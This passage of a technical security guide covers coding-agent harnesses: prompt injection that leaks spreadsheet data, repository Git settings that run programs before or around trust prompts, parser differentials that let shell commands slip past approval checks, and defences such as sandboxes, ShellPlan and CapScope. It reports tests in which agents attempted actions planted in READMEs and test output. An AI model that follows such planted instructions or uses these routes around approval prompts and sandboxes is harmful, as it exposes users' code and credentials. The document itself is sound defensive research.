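This restriction suits a finished report, but a financial model needs totals that respond to new assumptions. A list of allowed functions makes more sense there, since many models need little beyond arithmetic, conditions and lookups. It follows the same principle as restricting a language to a safe subset. Anthropic instead lists functions that require confirmation, including those that fetch external data, read files or run commands. Such a list has the weakness that Jeff King described for Git's settings, because any dangerous function left off it gets through.

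A leak may leave no trace in the finished workbook. In some of PromptArmor's tests, Claude mistook the formula for a failed image and replaced it with an ordinary chart after the data had leaked. Someone investigating a leak therefore needs a record of network requests and of every edit.

Converting an Excel file from the macro-enabled format to `.xlsx` removes its macros but keeps its formulas. The converter also has to read the original file, and a flaw in the converter can let an attacker take it over with a crafted file, even one without macros. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed 173 flaws in Office, 69 of them in Excel, according to Office Watch's *October 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026). Office 2021 received its last update that month. It is therefore best to convert strangers' documents inside a sandbox, with an up-to-date program.

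Office's Protected View opens a document read-only and keeps macros off. Office uses it automatically for files with the Mark of the Web, but an agent's files usually have no mark, so the user has to select it when opening them. Excel doesn't recalculate formulas in this view, so if the agent's software saved a formula without its result, the cell may show a zero or nothing. The user then has a good reason to click "Enable Editing".

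Hidden instructions can survive all of these choices, even conversion to CSV, and another agent that reads the document might follow them. PromptArmor recommends keeping untrusted content out of workbooks that contain sensitive data, and having administrators restrict the Excel features that make network requests.

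## Opening an unfamiliar folder safely

When a developer starts a coding agent in a folder, the harness completes several steps before it sends the model its first request. It reads the project's settings, then runs Git to find the current branch and changed files, which it lists in the text it gives the model. Next, it shows the trust prompt and waits for an answer before starting any tool servers and session hooks that the project defines.

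The user's answer to the trust prompt is supposed to decide whether the folder may configure or run programs, so nothing in the folder should take effect before then. If the harness has already started a program named in the folder, answering "no" doesn't prevent it from running. The agent's other protections don't help either. Approval prompts apply to the model's tool calls, and the model hasn't made any yet. The sandbox contains commands that the model requests, but the harness starts these programs itself, with the user's full permissions.

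### Claude Code before the prompt

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that three of the vulnerability reports it received about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 depended on this order of events. One concerned the project hook, described earlier, that ran before the trust prompt. All three fixes made Claude Code wait until the user accepted the prompt before parsing or executing project configuration.

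Postponing the parsing makes sense because, although reading a file doesn't run it, a program may pass what it reads to an interpreter. According to OSV's *GHSA-j4h9-wv2m-wrf7* (2025), an earlier flaw in Claude Code worked this way. At startup, the program read the user's email address from the repository's Git settings and inserted it into a shell command. A list of settings that name programs wouldn't include the email address, but the shell interpreted whatever that field contained.

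Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more flaws of this kind, which the security company Sonar reported. One was in the project's settings, which override the user's own and could start commands in two ways. The other was in the repository's Git configuration, and Anthropic needed two attempts to fix it. Version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, stopped running one Git command before the prompt, but Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five others before it. Because of how Claude Code called Git, the obvious settings had no effect on these commands, but a less obvious one did start a program. Version 2.0.71 fixed this in December.

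A reviewer could reasonably have judged those five commands harmless, since they only read information. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

### The September 2026 disclosure

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight findings in seven command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. In all eight, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the agent ran Git in the background, and Git started a program named in the repository's own configuration. That program ran outside the agent's sandbox, without an approval prompt. Manifold said it had also found this pattern in agents it did not name.

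OpenAI published three vulnerability records on the same day, covering different Git settings in Codex and crediting three unrelated research groups. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), opening a prepared workspace in the desktop app was enough to trigger the flaw, without a trust prompt. This record has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, while the other two have 7.3, although an attacker has to deliver a prepared repository in all three cases.

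The victim has to receive the folder as files, because cloning a repository doesn't copy its configuration. This requirement limits the danger a good deal. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) puts the probability of exploitation below 1% and shows no entry for the flaw in the US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. But Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies usually inherit a client's old site as a folder, because the client never had a repository address to give them.

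The flaws also seem to have been easy to find. According to paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026), vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates of ones they already had. Another researcher had reported one of the Codex flaws on 2 June through Pwn2Own, a hacking contest (Zero Day Initiative, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting*, 2026).

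These are the published fixes:

| Agent | Fix |
|---|---|
| goose | Version 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | Version 0.131.0 |
| Codex Desktop | Version 26.519.22136 on macOS, 26.519.21041 on Windows (26.519.2081.0 from the Microsoft Store) |
| Cursor | Fixed, but paddo found no advisory |
| Claude Code, one of two findings | Version 2.1.196 |
| Hermes Agent | Merged on 2 September 2026, after version 0.21.0 |

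Four of the eight findings were still open when Manifold retested them on 1 September. Hermes Agent's developers merged their fix the next day. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* lists versions 0.18.2 through 0.21.0 as affected. Version 0.21.0 was still the newest release when HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* described the fix, so users had to install the corrected code themselves or wait for the next release.

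Qwen Code and Grok Build had no fix at the time of the retest. The status of the remaining Claude Code finding is less clear. Digital Matters still called it unresolved in a 28 September article. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* found that Claude Code builds from 2.1.263 onwards neutralise several repository settings whenever they call Git, but did not claim that Anthropic made this change in response to Manifold's report. Manifold has withheld the details of the finding, so outsiders can't easily check whether the change covers it. Until the vendors confirm a fix, users of these three products shouldn't open folders that arrived with Git metadata inside.

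### Why the flaw came back

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) had the same flaw. Version 1.63.1, released in 2021, fixed it by not running Git until the user trusted the folder. JetBrains made a similar change to its editors soon afterwards. In March 2022, the researcher Justin Steven published a description of the problem and a list of affected programs, so the makers of coding agents had plenty of warning.

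Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code by December 2025, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026.

paddo attributes this to the kind of fix. VS Code has one rule in one place, which is that Git doesn't run before trust. Claude Code removes dangerous settings from individual Git calls, so a programmer who adds a feature that calls Git has to remember to remove them there too. This is a convincing explanation, although it leaves out that Anthropic's first fix did move a Git command to after the prompt. That fix also covered only one call, and the others stayed where they were.

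grith thinks the knowledge never reached the people building agents, and notes that neither Manifold nor the press coverage it had read mentioned Steven's work. It also recalls that Git's developers regard these settings as features and don't plan to change them. Every program that runs Git therefore has to protect itself, and the lesson VS Code learned did nothing for the next program.

VS Code's approach of holding Git back until the user answers a trust prompt isn't enough for an agent, however. It gives no protection once the user says yes, and it can't work when the user isn't asked. Anthropic documents that Claude Code skips trust verification in non-interactive runs, which people use for automated jobs. Neutralising the settings works in both situations, but only for settings that somebody has anticipated.

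paddo tested Claude Code 2.1.259 in a non-interactive run, using a repository whose configuration named a harmless program that left a marker. No marker appeared, while plain Git in the same repository did produce one. For that setting, at least, the protection worked without a prompt. A harness should do both: wait for the answer where it can ask, and neutralise the settings in every call regardless.

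### What the question tells the user

Visual Studio Code prompts the user to say whether they trust the people who wrote a folder's files. The stated reason is that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious, whereas the user usually knows whether it came from their company, a friend or a stranger. This works for a company's own projects but less well for an archive, because the person who sent it may not have written the files and may never have looked at the Git metadata. An attacker can also give the user a reason to trust the files, as the fake recruiters did.

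Visual Studio Magazine reported in July 2021, when VS Code's folder trust feature was new, that VS Code told users that in a trusted folder tasks could run, debugging was on, and all workspace settings and extensions applied. That list covers the general categories but doesn't show which commands a given folder would run. Agents differ in how much they show. According to fixvibecode, a secondary source, the security company Adversa AI found Claude Code's dialog the least informative of those it compared, while Google's Gemini CLI lists what it is about to run and lets the user refuse individual tool servers.

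The harness has to read a project's configuration to show its commands, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's decision not to parse that configuration before consent. It can show the commands and respect that decision if a separate recogniser extracts the relevant fields and displays them as plain text, without passing anything to the code that applies settings. The display would still be incomplete, because a script named in a hook may call another script, and the user would see only the first script's name.

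The prompt also allows only a single yes or no. A developer may want an agent to read and edit a stranger's code without starting the stranger's tool servers, but there may be no option for that. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, Anthropic's position is that accepting the folder means consenting to its whole configuration. This rule is clear, and a developer who builds the project will run its code anyway. But many people open a project only to find out whether they want to build it, and they have to answer the prompt before they have seen what they need to make that decision.

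Agreeing to trust a project can let its code run before the user types anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* reports that this happened in both Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on a Mac. Newer versions may behave differently, but the vendors had little reason to treat the results as bugs, since the user had agreed to trust the project.

Codex and Claude Code each show a further approval prompt for some of the project's programs, but not the same ones. Codex shows one for hooks but, in the tests, did not show one for the project's tool server. Claude Code has no separate prompt for hooks, but Anthropic documents one for the tool servers in a project's `.mcp.json` file. Someone who uses both products could easily assume that a protection in one also exists in the other. In VS Code, one decision can cover both the workspace and its tool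 servers, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

Datadog recommends treating trust in a project "like running its setup script". This describes what accepting a trust dialog means better than wording about authors does, and vendors could use it there.

Trusting a folder in VS Code also trusts its subfolders, so a stranger's project unpacked inside a trusted folder may open without a trust prompt. It's safer to keep unfamiliar projects in a separate, untrusted folder. Claude Code remembers trust in the user's home folder only for the current session, which avoids the worst case of permanently trusting everything in it.

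Claude Code also had a flaw in how it worked out which folder it was in. It relied on a file inside a repository to decide whether the user had already trusted that repository, without checking the file's contents. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) explains that a crafted repository, delivered by an ordinary clone, could therefore be treated as a different folder that the user had trusted, and run its hooks without a prompt.

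### Looking without trusting

In VS Code, a user who declines to trust a folder can still read it in restricted mode, which disables or limits the features that could run its code. According to Visual Studio Code, a banner appears at the top of the window, and the user can grant trust later.

The Zed editor has a similar mode. It doesn't parse the project's settings until the user trusts the folder, and when the user clears all trust decisions, Zed restarts so that no untrusted settings or tool servers remain active. Codex has a partial equivalent. Since version 0.122.0, it has ignored hooks and execution policies in projects the user hasn't trusted.

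A restricted mode restricts only the features its developers have connected to it. Before version 0.227.1, Zed ran a program named in a repository's Git configuration even when the user opened the folder in untrusted mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44465* (2026). The mode covered Zed's own settings, but Zed still called Git, which read the repository's configuration file.

The other drawback is that VS Code turns its agents off in restricted mode, so a user can't get an agent's help there in understanding an unfamiliar project. Many will trust the folder just to get the agent back. A disposable machine is a better place to use an agent on such a project.

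### A procedure for unfamiliar folders

The first step is to update Git, the editor and the agent, since most of the flaws above have fixes. The next is to ask for the repository's address and clone it, which removes the route that all eight of Manifold's findings used. It's sensible to leave out the other repositories the project includes until you have looked at the main one, because of the recursive-clone flaw described in The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026).

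This step usually fails because the sender has only a folder. Before opening anything in an editor or agent, you can check the folder for a `.git` subfolder that your own Git didn't create. If there is one, you can ask for the source files without it, or unpack the archive on a disposable machine and make a clone there.

The next step is to inspect the project before trusting it. A clone still includes every tracked file, including editor tasks and agent settings. VS Code recommends reading unfamiliar projects in restricted mode and checking their tasks, hooks and tool-server commands. A plain text viewer is safer still, provided the terminal's command prompt doesn't run Git automatically. The Git and project-file tables in earlier sections show where to look. A careful inspection follows each reference to the script it names and covers the version of the files you intend to run.

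An inspection can easily miss something without any sign that it has. Datadog offers a search for common settings but warns that a project may still be dangerous when the search finds nothing. HOL gives the same warning about a search for risky Git settings, because the fix for Hermes Agent had to close more routes than the one in the original report. The next step is therefore still needed after a clean inspection.

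It's best to open the folder for the first time in a virtual machine or container that you can delete and that holds no credentials. There, you can accept the trust prompt and record which programs start. Datadog advises paying extra attention to anything that runs before the first prompt. Some of the programs you record will be legitimate, so it helps to compare each one with the project's files. If nothing in your inspection explains a program, that's a sign you missed something.

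The disposable machine may be less separate than it looks, for example because it shares a folder with your main computer or can use your login keys. You can check this before adding the unfamiliar folder by trying, from inside the disposable machine, to read a credential and to change a file on the main computer. Both attempts should fail. Even then, a first run without visible problems is only limited evidence that the folder is safe, since a malicious program can wait for a particular date or for a file that the test machine lacks. If you need the project only for a review or a job interview, you have no reason to move it to your main computer.

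Finally, whoever builds the harness should send all of its Git calls through one piece of code that overrides, for each call, any repository settings that name a program to run. Users can't do this reliably in their own Git settings, because the repository's settings override those. Values supplied with the call override both. grith, which sells a security product for agents, tested Git's protection against embedded bare repositories and found that Git still ran a prepared repository's program with the protection on. Git stopped running it only when the call itself blanked the setting that named the program. The setting exists to make Git faster, so blanking it has a small drawback: the harness may take longer to list the changed files in a very large project.

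The fix for Hermes Agent had to cover seven parts of the agent that, according to HOL, called Git automatically. It neutralises hooks, credential helpers, pagers, editors and comparison programs. The developers tested ten routes with a real copy of Git, and the fix blocked all ten. Comparison programs needed two switches because each blocked only one of two routes.

This protection fails when a later feature calls Git directly, as the return of the flaw in Claude Code suggests. Users won't notice because the feature works normally. Developers can catch the failure by running a test like paddo's before every release. They open a repository whose settings point to harmless programs that leave a marker when they run, leave the trust prompt unanswered, and check that no marker appears. They also need to confirm that plain Git produces the markers in the same repository, since otherwise their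 absence doesn't show that the protection works. The test has to include non-interactive runs too.

If someone has already opened a delivered folder with an affected version, a program may have read anything the agent could access. In that case, HOL advises replacing the model provider credentials and making a fresh clone from a trusted source.

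## Making the check and the tool read a request the same way

After the user accepts a folder and gives the agent a task, the harness checks each action the model requests and passes the permitted ones to a shell, the file system or Git. The check and the tool usually have separate code for reading the request. If they read it differently, the harness approves one action and the tool performs another. This mismatch is called a parser differential.

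### The Android "Master Key" flaw

An Android app is a ZIP archive that includes a signed list of its files' hashes. Android checks the files against this list before installing the app, to detect changes made after the developer signed it. A flaw made public in 2013 let attackers change a published app without breaking the developer's signature. NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists Android 1.6 to 4.2 as affected. *APK duplicate file* (2013), an entry in a database of Android flaws, credits the discovery to Jeff Forristal of Bluebox Security. It dates the fix to 18 February 2013, more than four months before the public report.

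A ZIP archive may contain two files with the same name, and the format doesn't specify which one a program should use, as Ali and Smith explain in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. Android's verifier stored the files in a table where a later file replaced an earlier one of the same name. The installer used a different kind of table, which returned the first. Cisco Talos, a security research group, also reports that the verifier checked only the last duplicate and Android then loaded the first.

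| Position in the archive | Name | Contents | Which program used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | `menu.txt` | The attacker's | The installer |
| Second | `menu.txt` | The developer's original | The verifier |

The hash of the original file was correct, so the signature check passed and Android installed the attacker's file. Testing either program alone would probably have missed the problem, because each worked properly as long as no two files had the same name.

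Besides moving to a shared parser, Android could have rejected archives with duplicate names, so that nobody had to decide which duplicate was the right one. But this would not have stopped a related Android flaw, in which the verifier treated a length as a signed number. A large enough length came out negative, so the verifier looked for the file's contents in the wrong place. A shared parser protects against both flaws because, even if it makes a mistake, Android verifies the same bytes that it installs.

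### The general form

An attacker needs an input that the check reads as a permitted action and the tool reads as a forbidden one. The check accepts the input, and the tool then performs the forbidden action. In the Android flaw, the check was the verifier, the tool was the installer and the input was the archive. In a coding agent, the check may be the harness's permission check, the tool a shell, and the input a line of text from the model.

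Parsers can also disagree about invalid input. Apple's iOS had at least four parsers for XML, the text format it used to list an app's permissions. They handled malformed comments differently, though all of them should have rejected a file that contained one. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes how an app could therefore include permissions that one parser skipped as a comment and another accepted as real.

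Two programs can also break an input into the same parts but interpret it differently. Ali and Smith give an example from GitLab, a code-hosting service, where one server screened web requests before passing them to another. The second server applied a header that changed the request's type, while the first ignored it. Comparing how the two servers parsed the request would have shown no difference.

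JSON has much the same weakness as ZIP. Its standard recommends that the names within an object be unique but doesn't require it, and parsers choose different values when a name occurs twice. A filter on an agent's settings files may therefore approve one value while the editor may use the other. The filter should reject any file with a repeated name.

### Why comparing the parsers is not enough

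Shell commands are a much harder case than settings files. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass approval for shell commands. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents and 113 concerned the open-source agent OpenClaw.

Li also built a tool that tests for such flaws. It gives a command to an agent's unmodified checker and separately runs the same command in Bash, a common Linux shell, inside an isolated container. If the checker allows a command whose actual effects break the policy, the tool records a violation. Li tested eight agents and found 17 distinct causes of violations, two of which were permissive defaults rather than defects. The vendors received private reports of the new defects on 22 November 2026 and have 90 days to fix them before Li publishes the details.

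In further trials, Li ran the agents with each of two AI models, and all 16 combinations produced a forbidden effect. In most of these trials, Li directly asked the models to run the test commands, so the results show that the flaws can be exploited in complete products but not how often an attacker would succeed.

Testing like this can find differences between the two parsers, but showing that none remain requires a proof. No general procedure can determine whether two ambiguous context-free grammars describe the same language. Ali and Smith argue that security depends instead on whether the grammars also produce the same tree for every input, since two grammars can accept the same inputs and still divide them up differently. An algorithm can decide this stricter question for any two context-free grammars. It puts brackets around each part of an input, so that the tree becomes part of the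 text, and the bracketed languages are simple enough to compare.

This doesn't help much with a shell. Few real parsers come with a grammar, and their rules are often scattered through code that does other work. Ali and Smith found one that searched its input with `grep`, a text-search program. The meaning of a shell command also depends on the machine. In `cat *.txt`, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of matching files in the current folder, so the same line can have different effects in two folders. And GitLab's two servers would have passed a comparison of trees.

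### Names and objects

Commey describes the problem without referring to parsers. A check inspects a *name*, such as a path or the text of a command, but the effect depends on an *object*, such as the file that the operating system opens. Commey finds this gap in five layers of a coding agent:

| Layer | What the check inspects | What takes effect | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | The text of a path | The file that the operating system opens | Finding the actual file first and applying the rules to it |
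| Command arguments | The command's name or first words | Whatever the program does with all its arguments | Rules about the whole command, and a sandbox around the program |
| Repository configuration | A Git command | Programs named in the repository's settings | Fixing the repository and the dangerous settings for each call, and a sandbox around Git |
| Files passed to other tools | The path of a file the agent writes | A program that another tool later starts because of that file | Rules about the file that makes the tool act, whatever its folder is called |
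| Approvals | The request a person saw | The request that runs, perhaps minutes later | Tying the approval to the request and to the actual object |

Commey built a prototype for macOS that applies these remedies. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't open the workspace's files, start programs or use the network. It has to send each request to a separate program, the broker, which finds the object, decides whether to allow the action, and checks that it is still acting on the same object.

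The broker follows any links in a path as the operating system would and applies its rules to the file it reaches. It also ignores letter case, because many Macs do. If a file has several names, the broker can't easily tell whether one of the others is on the protected list, so reading the file requires approval, and the broker won't start any program while the workspace contains such a file. This causes some needless refusals, because Git creates these files when it clones a repository from the same disk.

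For Git, the broker fixes the values of 14 settings on every call. It can't do this for filters and other settings whose names the repository chooses, so it relies on the sandbox to stop Git from starting programs outside its own installation. A harness that only overrides known settings lacks this protection.

Files meant for other tools are a problem when those tools recognise a folder by its contents, as Git does with bare repositories and editors do with Python environments. Commey's rules protect a file that the tool needs to recognise the folder, so the folder's name doesn't matter. Somebody still has to add a rule for each tool.

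Human approval is also a check, in which a person reads the request. In an early version of the prototype, an approval covered only the request's parameters. After a reviewer approved a commit that corrected a typo, the agent could stage another file and include it in the approved commit. An approval now applies only to the agent that asked, the exact request, and the file or repository state at the time. It works once and expires after ten minutes. It doesn't yet record everything that a merge depends on, so Commey doesn't claim the same protection for merges.

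An approval prompt should also keep text from the agent visibly separate from the harness's own words. Ali and Smith describe a 2022 malware campaign in which an attached file's name read like part of the PDF reader's warning, so the warning seemed to include the words "has been verified" about the file. Commey's broker also shows the reviewer which file a request will actually reach, even if the agent called it something else.

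While building and reviewing the prototype, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of which were gaps between a name and an object. Commey had set out to remove this kind of flaw and still introduced it seven times, so careful programming alone is unlikely to keep it out of an ordinary harness.

### Changes between the check and the use

A correct decision about a file can become wrong before the tool opens the file. Suppose the harness checks the path `notes/today.txt` and finds an ordinary file in the workspace. If another process replaces the `notes` folder with a link to somewhere else before the harness opens that path, the operating system follows the link and opens a file that the harness didn't check. An agent may be able to arrange this by asking the harness to run a program that leaves a background process behind.

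Programmers have known about these check-to-use races for decades, and they usually prevent them by not using the path again after the check. Commey's broker opens the workspace folder and then each folder along the path, refusing any links. When it reaches the file, it compares the file's identifying number with the one it recorded during the check. The broker also prevents the programs it starts from creating further processes, so none can keep running in the background.

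Commey tested these two protections against a process that swapped a folder for a link. The attack succeeded in all ten trials with both protections turned off, but never with either one turned on. The trials covered only this kind of swap. The protections also assume that nothing outside the broker's control, such as the user's editor, changes the workspace at the same time. Many build tools need to start other programs, so a ban on new processes stops them from working.

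The address a hostname points to can change in the same way. Before Codex allows a connection, it can look up the hostname and block the connection if the address is private, but the name may point to a different address by the time the program connects. OpenAI says this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that full protection would require the program to connect to the address Codex checked.

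An approval can leave even more time for changes, because the person may take several minutes to answer or the harness may save the answer for weeks. In Codex, for example, a saved approval of a hook covers the hook's definition but not the script it names, so the script can change without a new approval.

### Reading the request once

A harness can most reliably meet LangSec's equivalence principle by parsing each request once and giving the tool the parsed result instead of the original text.

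Li's ShellPlan does this for shell commands. It translates a command into a plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments, and any input or output files. It checks the plan and then starts those programs without a shell, so no second parser can find another command in the text. Li proved that ShellPlan starts only programs from the approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own.

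ShellPlan also refuses any command that uses shell features it doesn't support, following the LangSec advice to reject unclear input rather than repair it. Momot and colleagues blame the repair of faulty files for much of the trouble with PDF and Flash, because an outside checker can't tell which faults are attacks and which the program reading the file will correct. A harness that repairs a command before checking it creates the same difficulty if the shell later receives the original version.

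The equivalence principle doesn't cover cases where the check and the tool parse a path the same way but reach different files because of a link or a recent change. The check can handle links by basing its decision on the file the path leads to, and later changes by tying its approval to that file. A harness needs both measures even if it has only one parser.

In Li's tests, ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 harmful commands. When ten AI models did short tasks, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without any check and in none with ShellPlan. It typically added about a millisecond per task. The six most capable models completed all 36 standard programming tasks with ShellPlan. The four smaller models completed 13 of 24, compared with 17 when nothing checked their commands. They were less able to find another way to do the job after a refusal.

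The results on recorded work by other agents were more mixed. ShellPlan accepted 75% of the read-only steps from one collection of programming tasks but none of the 108 from another, where every command began by changing folders. ShellPlan can't yet track these changes, so a person would have had to review each of those harmless steps.

Li also found several security flaws in earlier versions of ShellPlan, and one rare case remains in the tested version. A single parser removes one source of error, but its rules can still be wrong. It also checks only the commands that the model requests, not programs that the harness starts by itself when a folder opens.

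### Command names and whole commands

The simplest permission rule allows commands by name, for example every command that starts with `grep`. But many programs that people use only for reading have options that write a file or start another program, so you can't tell everything a program can do from its name.

According to OpenAI's documentation, when Codex is in the mode that asks about untrusted commands, it automatically runs only read operations known to be safe. It requires approval for destructive Git operations and for Git options that redirect output or override the configuration. Adding an option to a harmless `git` command can therefore make it require approval.

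Li's work suggests how much rules about each program's arguments matter. An early version of ShellPlan parsed each command only once but had no such rules. It allowed 32 of 55 harmful test commands, all of them built from ordinary reading programs. The final version lists the permitted options for each of 20 programs and allowed none of the 55.

Commey's broker instead lists the Git options it forbids. Since Git accepts shortened option names, the broker has to reject every abbreviation of a forbidden option. A list of permitted options is safer, for the same reason that Jeff King preferred a list of safe Git settings.

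A check that applies rules to whole commands must also parse each program's options, and it may parse them differently than the program does. Li tested more than a thousand options to see whether ShellPlan and the actual programs agreed on when an option takes the next word as its value. The first round found nine disagreements and the last found none. Someone has to repeat this comparison when the programs change.

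No rule about arguments can make a general-purpose interpreter such as Python safe, because its input can be any program. Test runners have the same problem, since they execute files from the project. It makes sense to write detailed rules for a few dozen reading commands that agents use constantly, and to rely on the sandbox for the rest.

### Fixing permissions before the agent reads the project

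All these checks test whether an action is acceptable in general, but an action can be normal for a programming project and still be unrelated to the user's request. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) propose CapScope, a harness extension that gives each agent only the permissions, called capabilities, that its part of the task requires. Each capability allows reading under a certain path, writing under a certain path, or running commands that begin with certain arguments.

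CapScope sets the agent's permissions before the agent reads any of the project's files. In a separate call, a language model receives only the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and stores the resulting permissions where the agent can't change them. A malicious instruction that the agent reads later can't add to these permissions.

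When the main agent delegates work, each of the other agents gets a smaller set of permissions. Suppose a user asks for a login module to be repaired. One agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains a forged instruction to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. A policy shared by both agents would have to allow changes to the source code, because the repair needs them. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the test output has no write permission, so the harness refuses the change even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

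Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid instructions in five kinds of place, such as the README or the test output, and ran every combination three times under four sets of rules:

| Rules | Runs in which the attack took effect | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
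| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the attacks relied on ordinary actions that no such list would forbid. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness allowed it in only three. All three came through `AGENTS.md`, which the main agent reads before it delegates work. An instruction there can influence which permissions the main agent requests for the other agents, but those permissions can't exceed the limits for the whole task.

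On average, CapScope took more than twice as long as the unrestricted agent, partly because the model often kept trying after a refusal, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out a permission that the task needed. A person could have granted it, but the experiment did not allow that. Larger tasks are harder to predict and would probably produce more such omissions. The experiment also used only one model, qwen3.5-flash, and the rates could be quite different with another.

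CapScope doesn't replace the other measures. It follows links before it compares a path with a permission, and it checks each part of a compound command separately. But the harness's usual tools then carry out the request, so there is still a gap in time between the check and the use. CapScope also can't control what a permitted command does. An agent allowed to run the tests can run any code in the test files, so Bouras and colleagues still recommend running the process in a sandbox.

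## Limiting what the agent's files can do outside the sandbox

If a sandboxed agent changes a test and the developer later runs it from an ordinary terminal, the agent's changes run with the developer's full permissions, as in the handoff problem.

For this reason, OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents Codex's access rules, tells users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package-manager hooks, shell startup files and shared folders as sensitive. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports on Pillar Security's tests of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later act on.

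A sandbox builder can make some files read-only, require approval before the agent changes them, keep the agent's folder on a separate machine, or have interpreters check each file with the operating system before acting on its contents.

### Protected paths

By default, Codex lets sandboxed commands write anywhere in the workspace except a few protected paths, which are read-only along with everything inside them. As of December 2026, OpenAI lists these as `.git`, plus `.agents` and `.codex` where they exist as folders. In some repositories, `.git` is a file that points to a metadata folder elsewhere, and Codex protects that folder too.

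When a read-only folder lies inside a writable one, something has to determine which rule wins. In Codex, the more specific path does, as in this example from OpenAI:

```
"." = "write"
".devcontainer" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The first line makes the workspace writable. The second makes one folder inside it read-only, in this case the folder that describes a development container. The third blocks all access to files whose names end in `.env`, which often hold passwords.

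On Linux, Codex enforces these rules with bubblewrap, a program that gives each command its own view of the file system. Bubblewrap can mount the workspace as writable and then mount `.git` over it as read-only. Any sandboxed program that tries to change a hook gets an error from the kernel. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt sandbox checks each attempted write against a list of rules.

This difference affects files that don't exist yet. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that can enclose all of Claude Code, uses the same two mechanisms. According to Anthropic, the runtime's macOS rules also cover repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list only at launch, so it doesn't protect anything created later. Anthropic therefore tells Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

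Claude Code's own list of protected paths is much longer than Codex's:

| What reads them | Protected folders and files |
|---|---|
| Git | `.git`, `.config/git`, `.gitconfig`, `.gitmodules` |
| Editors and development containers | `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.devcontainer`, `.devcontainer.json` |
| Programs that manage Git hooks | `.husky`, `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, Lefthook's settings |
| Package managers and build tools | `.cargo`, `.yarn`, `.mvn`, `.npmrc`; settings for Yarn, pnpm, Bun and Bazel; the Gradle and Maven wrapper settings |
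| Shells | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc`, `.profile`, `.envrc` and similar startup files |
| Claude Code | `.claude`, `.mcp.json`, `.claude.json`, folders that hold its extensions, and settings files the user named at launch |
| Other tools | `.ripgreprc`, `pyrightconfig.json` |

Anthropic makes a few exceptions inside `.claude`, for example for the agent's plans and notes.

Claude Code may still be able to write to a path on this list. In Manual mode, it asks the user first. In auto mode, a second AI model decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, the write goes ahead unchecked. The harness can apply these rules only to tool calls that pass through it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once a program has started, the harness can neither monitor nor control what it does. The operating system should therefore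 also block writes to important paths.

Read-only metadata interferes with ordinary work. Git records a commit by writing to `.git`, so an agent in Codex's default sandbox can't commit without permission to leave the sandbox. Anthropic's runtime protects only the hooks and configuration in that folder, so the agent can still commit, but this doesn't cover any place Git reads commands from that Anthropic doesn't know about.

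Lists like these always lag behind the tools, because a file can be added only after somebody discovers that a tool takes commands from it. An earlier copy of Anthropic's documentation listed five protected folders, and the current one lists ten. A team should therefore compare the vendor's list with its own inventory of files that start programs.

Roy recorded the growth of one such list, which blocked commands that could read a protected folder and a protected file. Four revisions in five weeks took it from 14 rules to 586. The first three added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but it corrected the rules for 15 commands that the list had blocked for the folder but not for the file. Roy's list covered reading, but a list of paths that an agent may not write to can have the same gaps.

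Reversing the rule avoids much of this work. For example, a Codex profile can make the whole workspace read-only except for `src` and `docs`. If a future tool reads its settings from the project's main folder, those settings will already be protected. Some builds will fail because they write elsewhere, and the user will have to add folders to the profile, but these failures are easy to notice. The agent can still change the source code in `src`, which the developer will eventually run.

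### Approving sensitive writes

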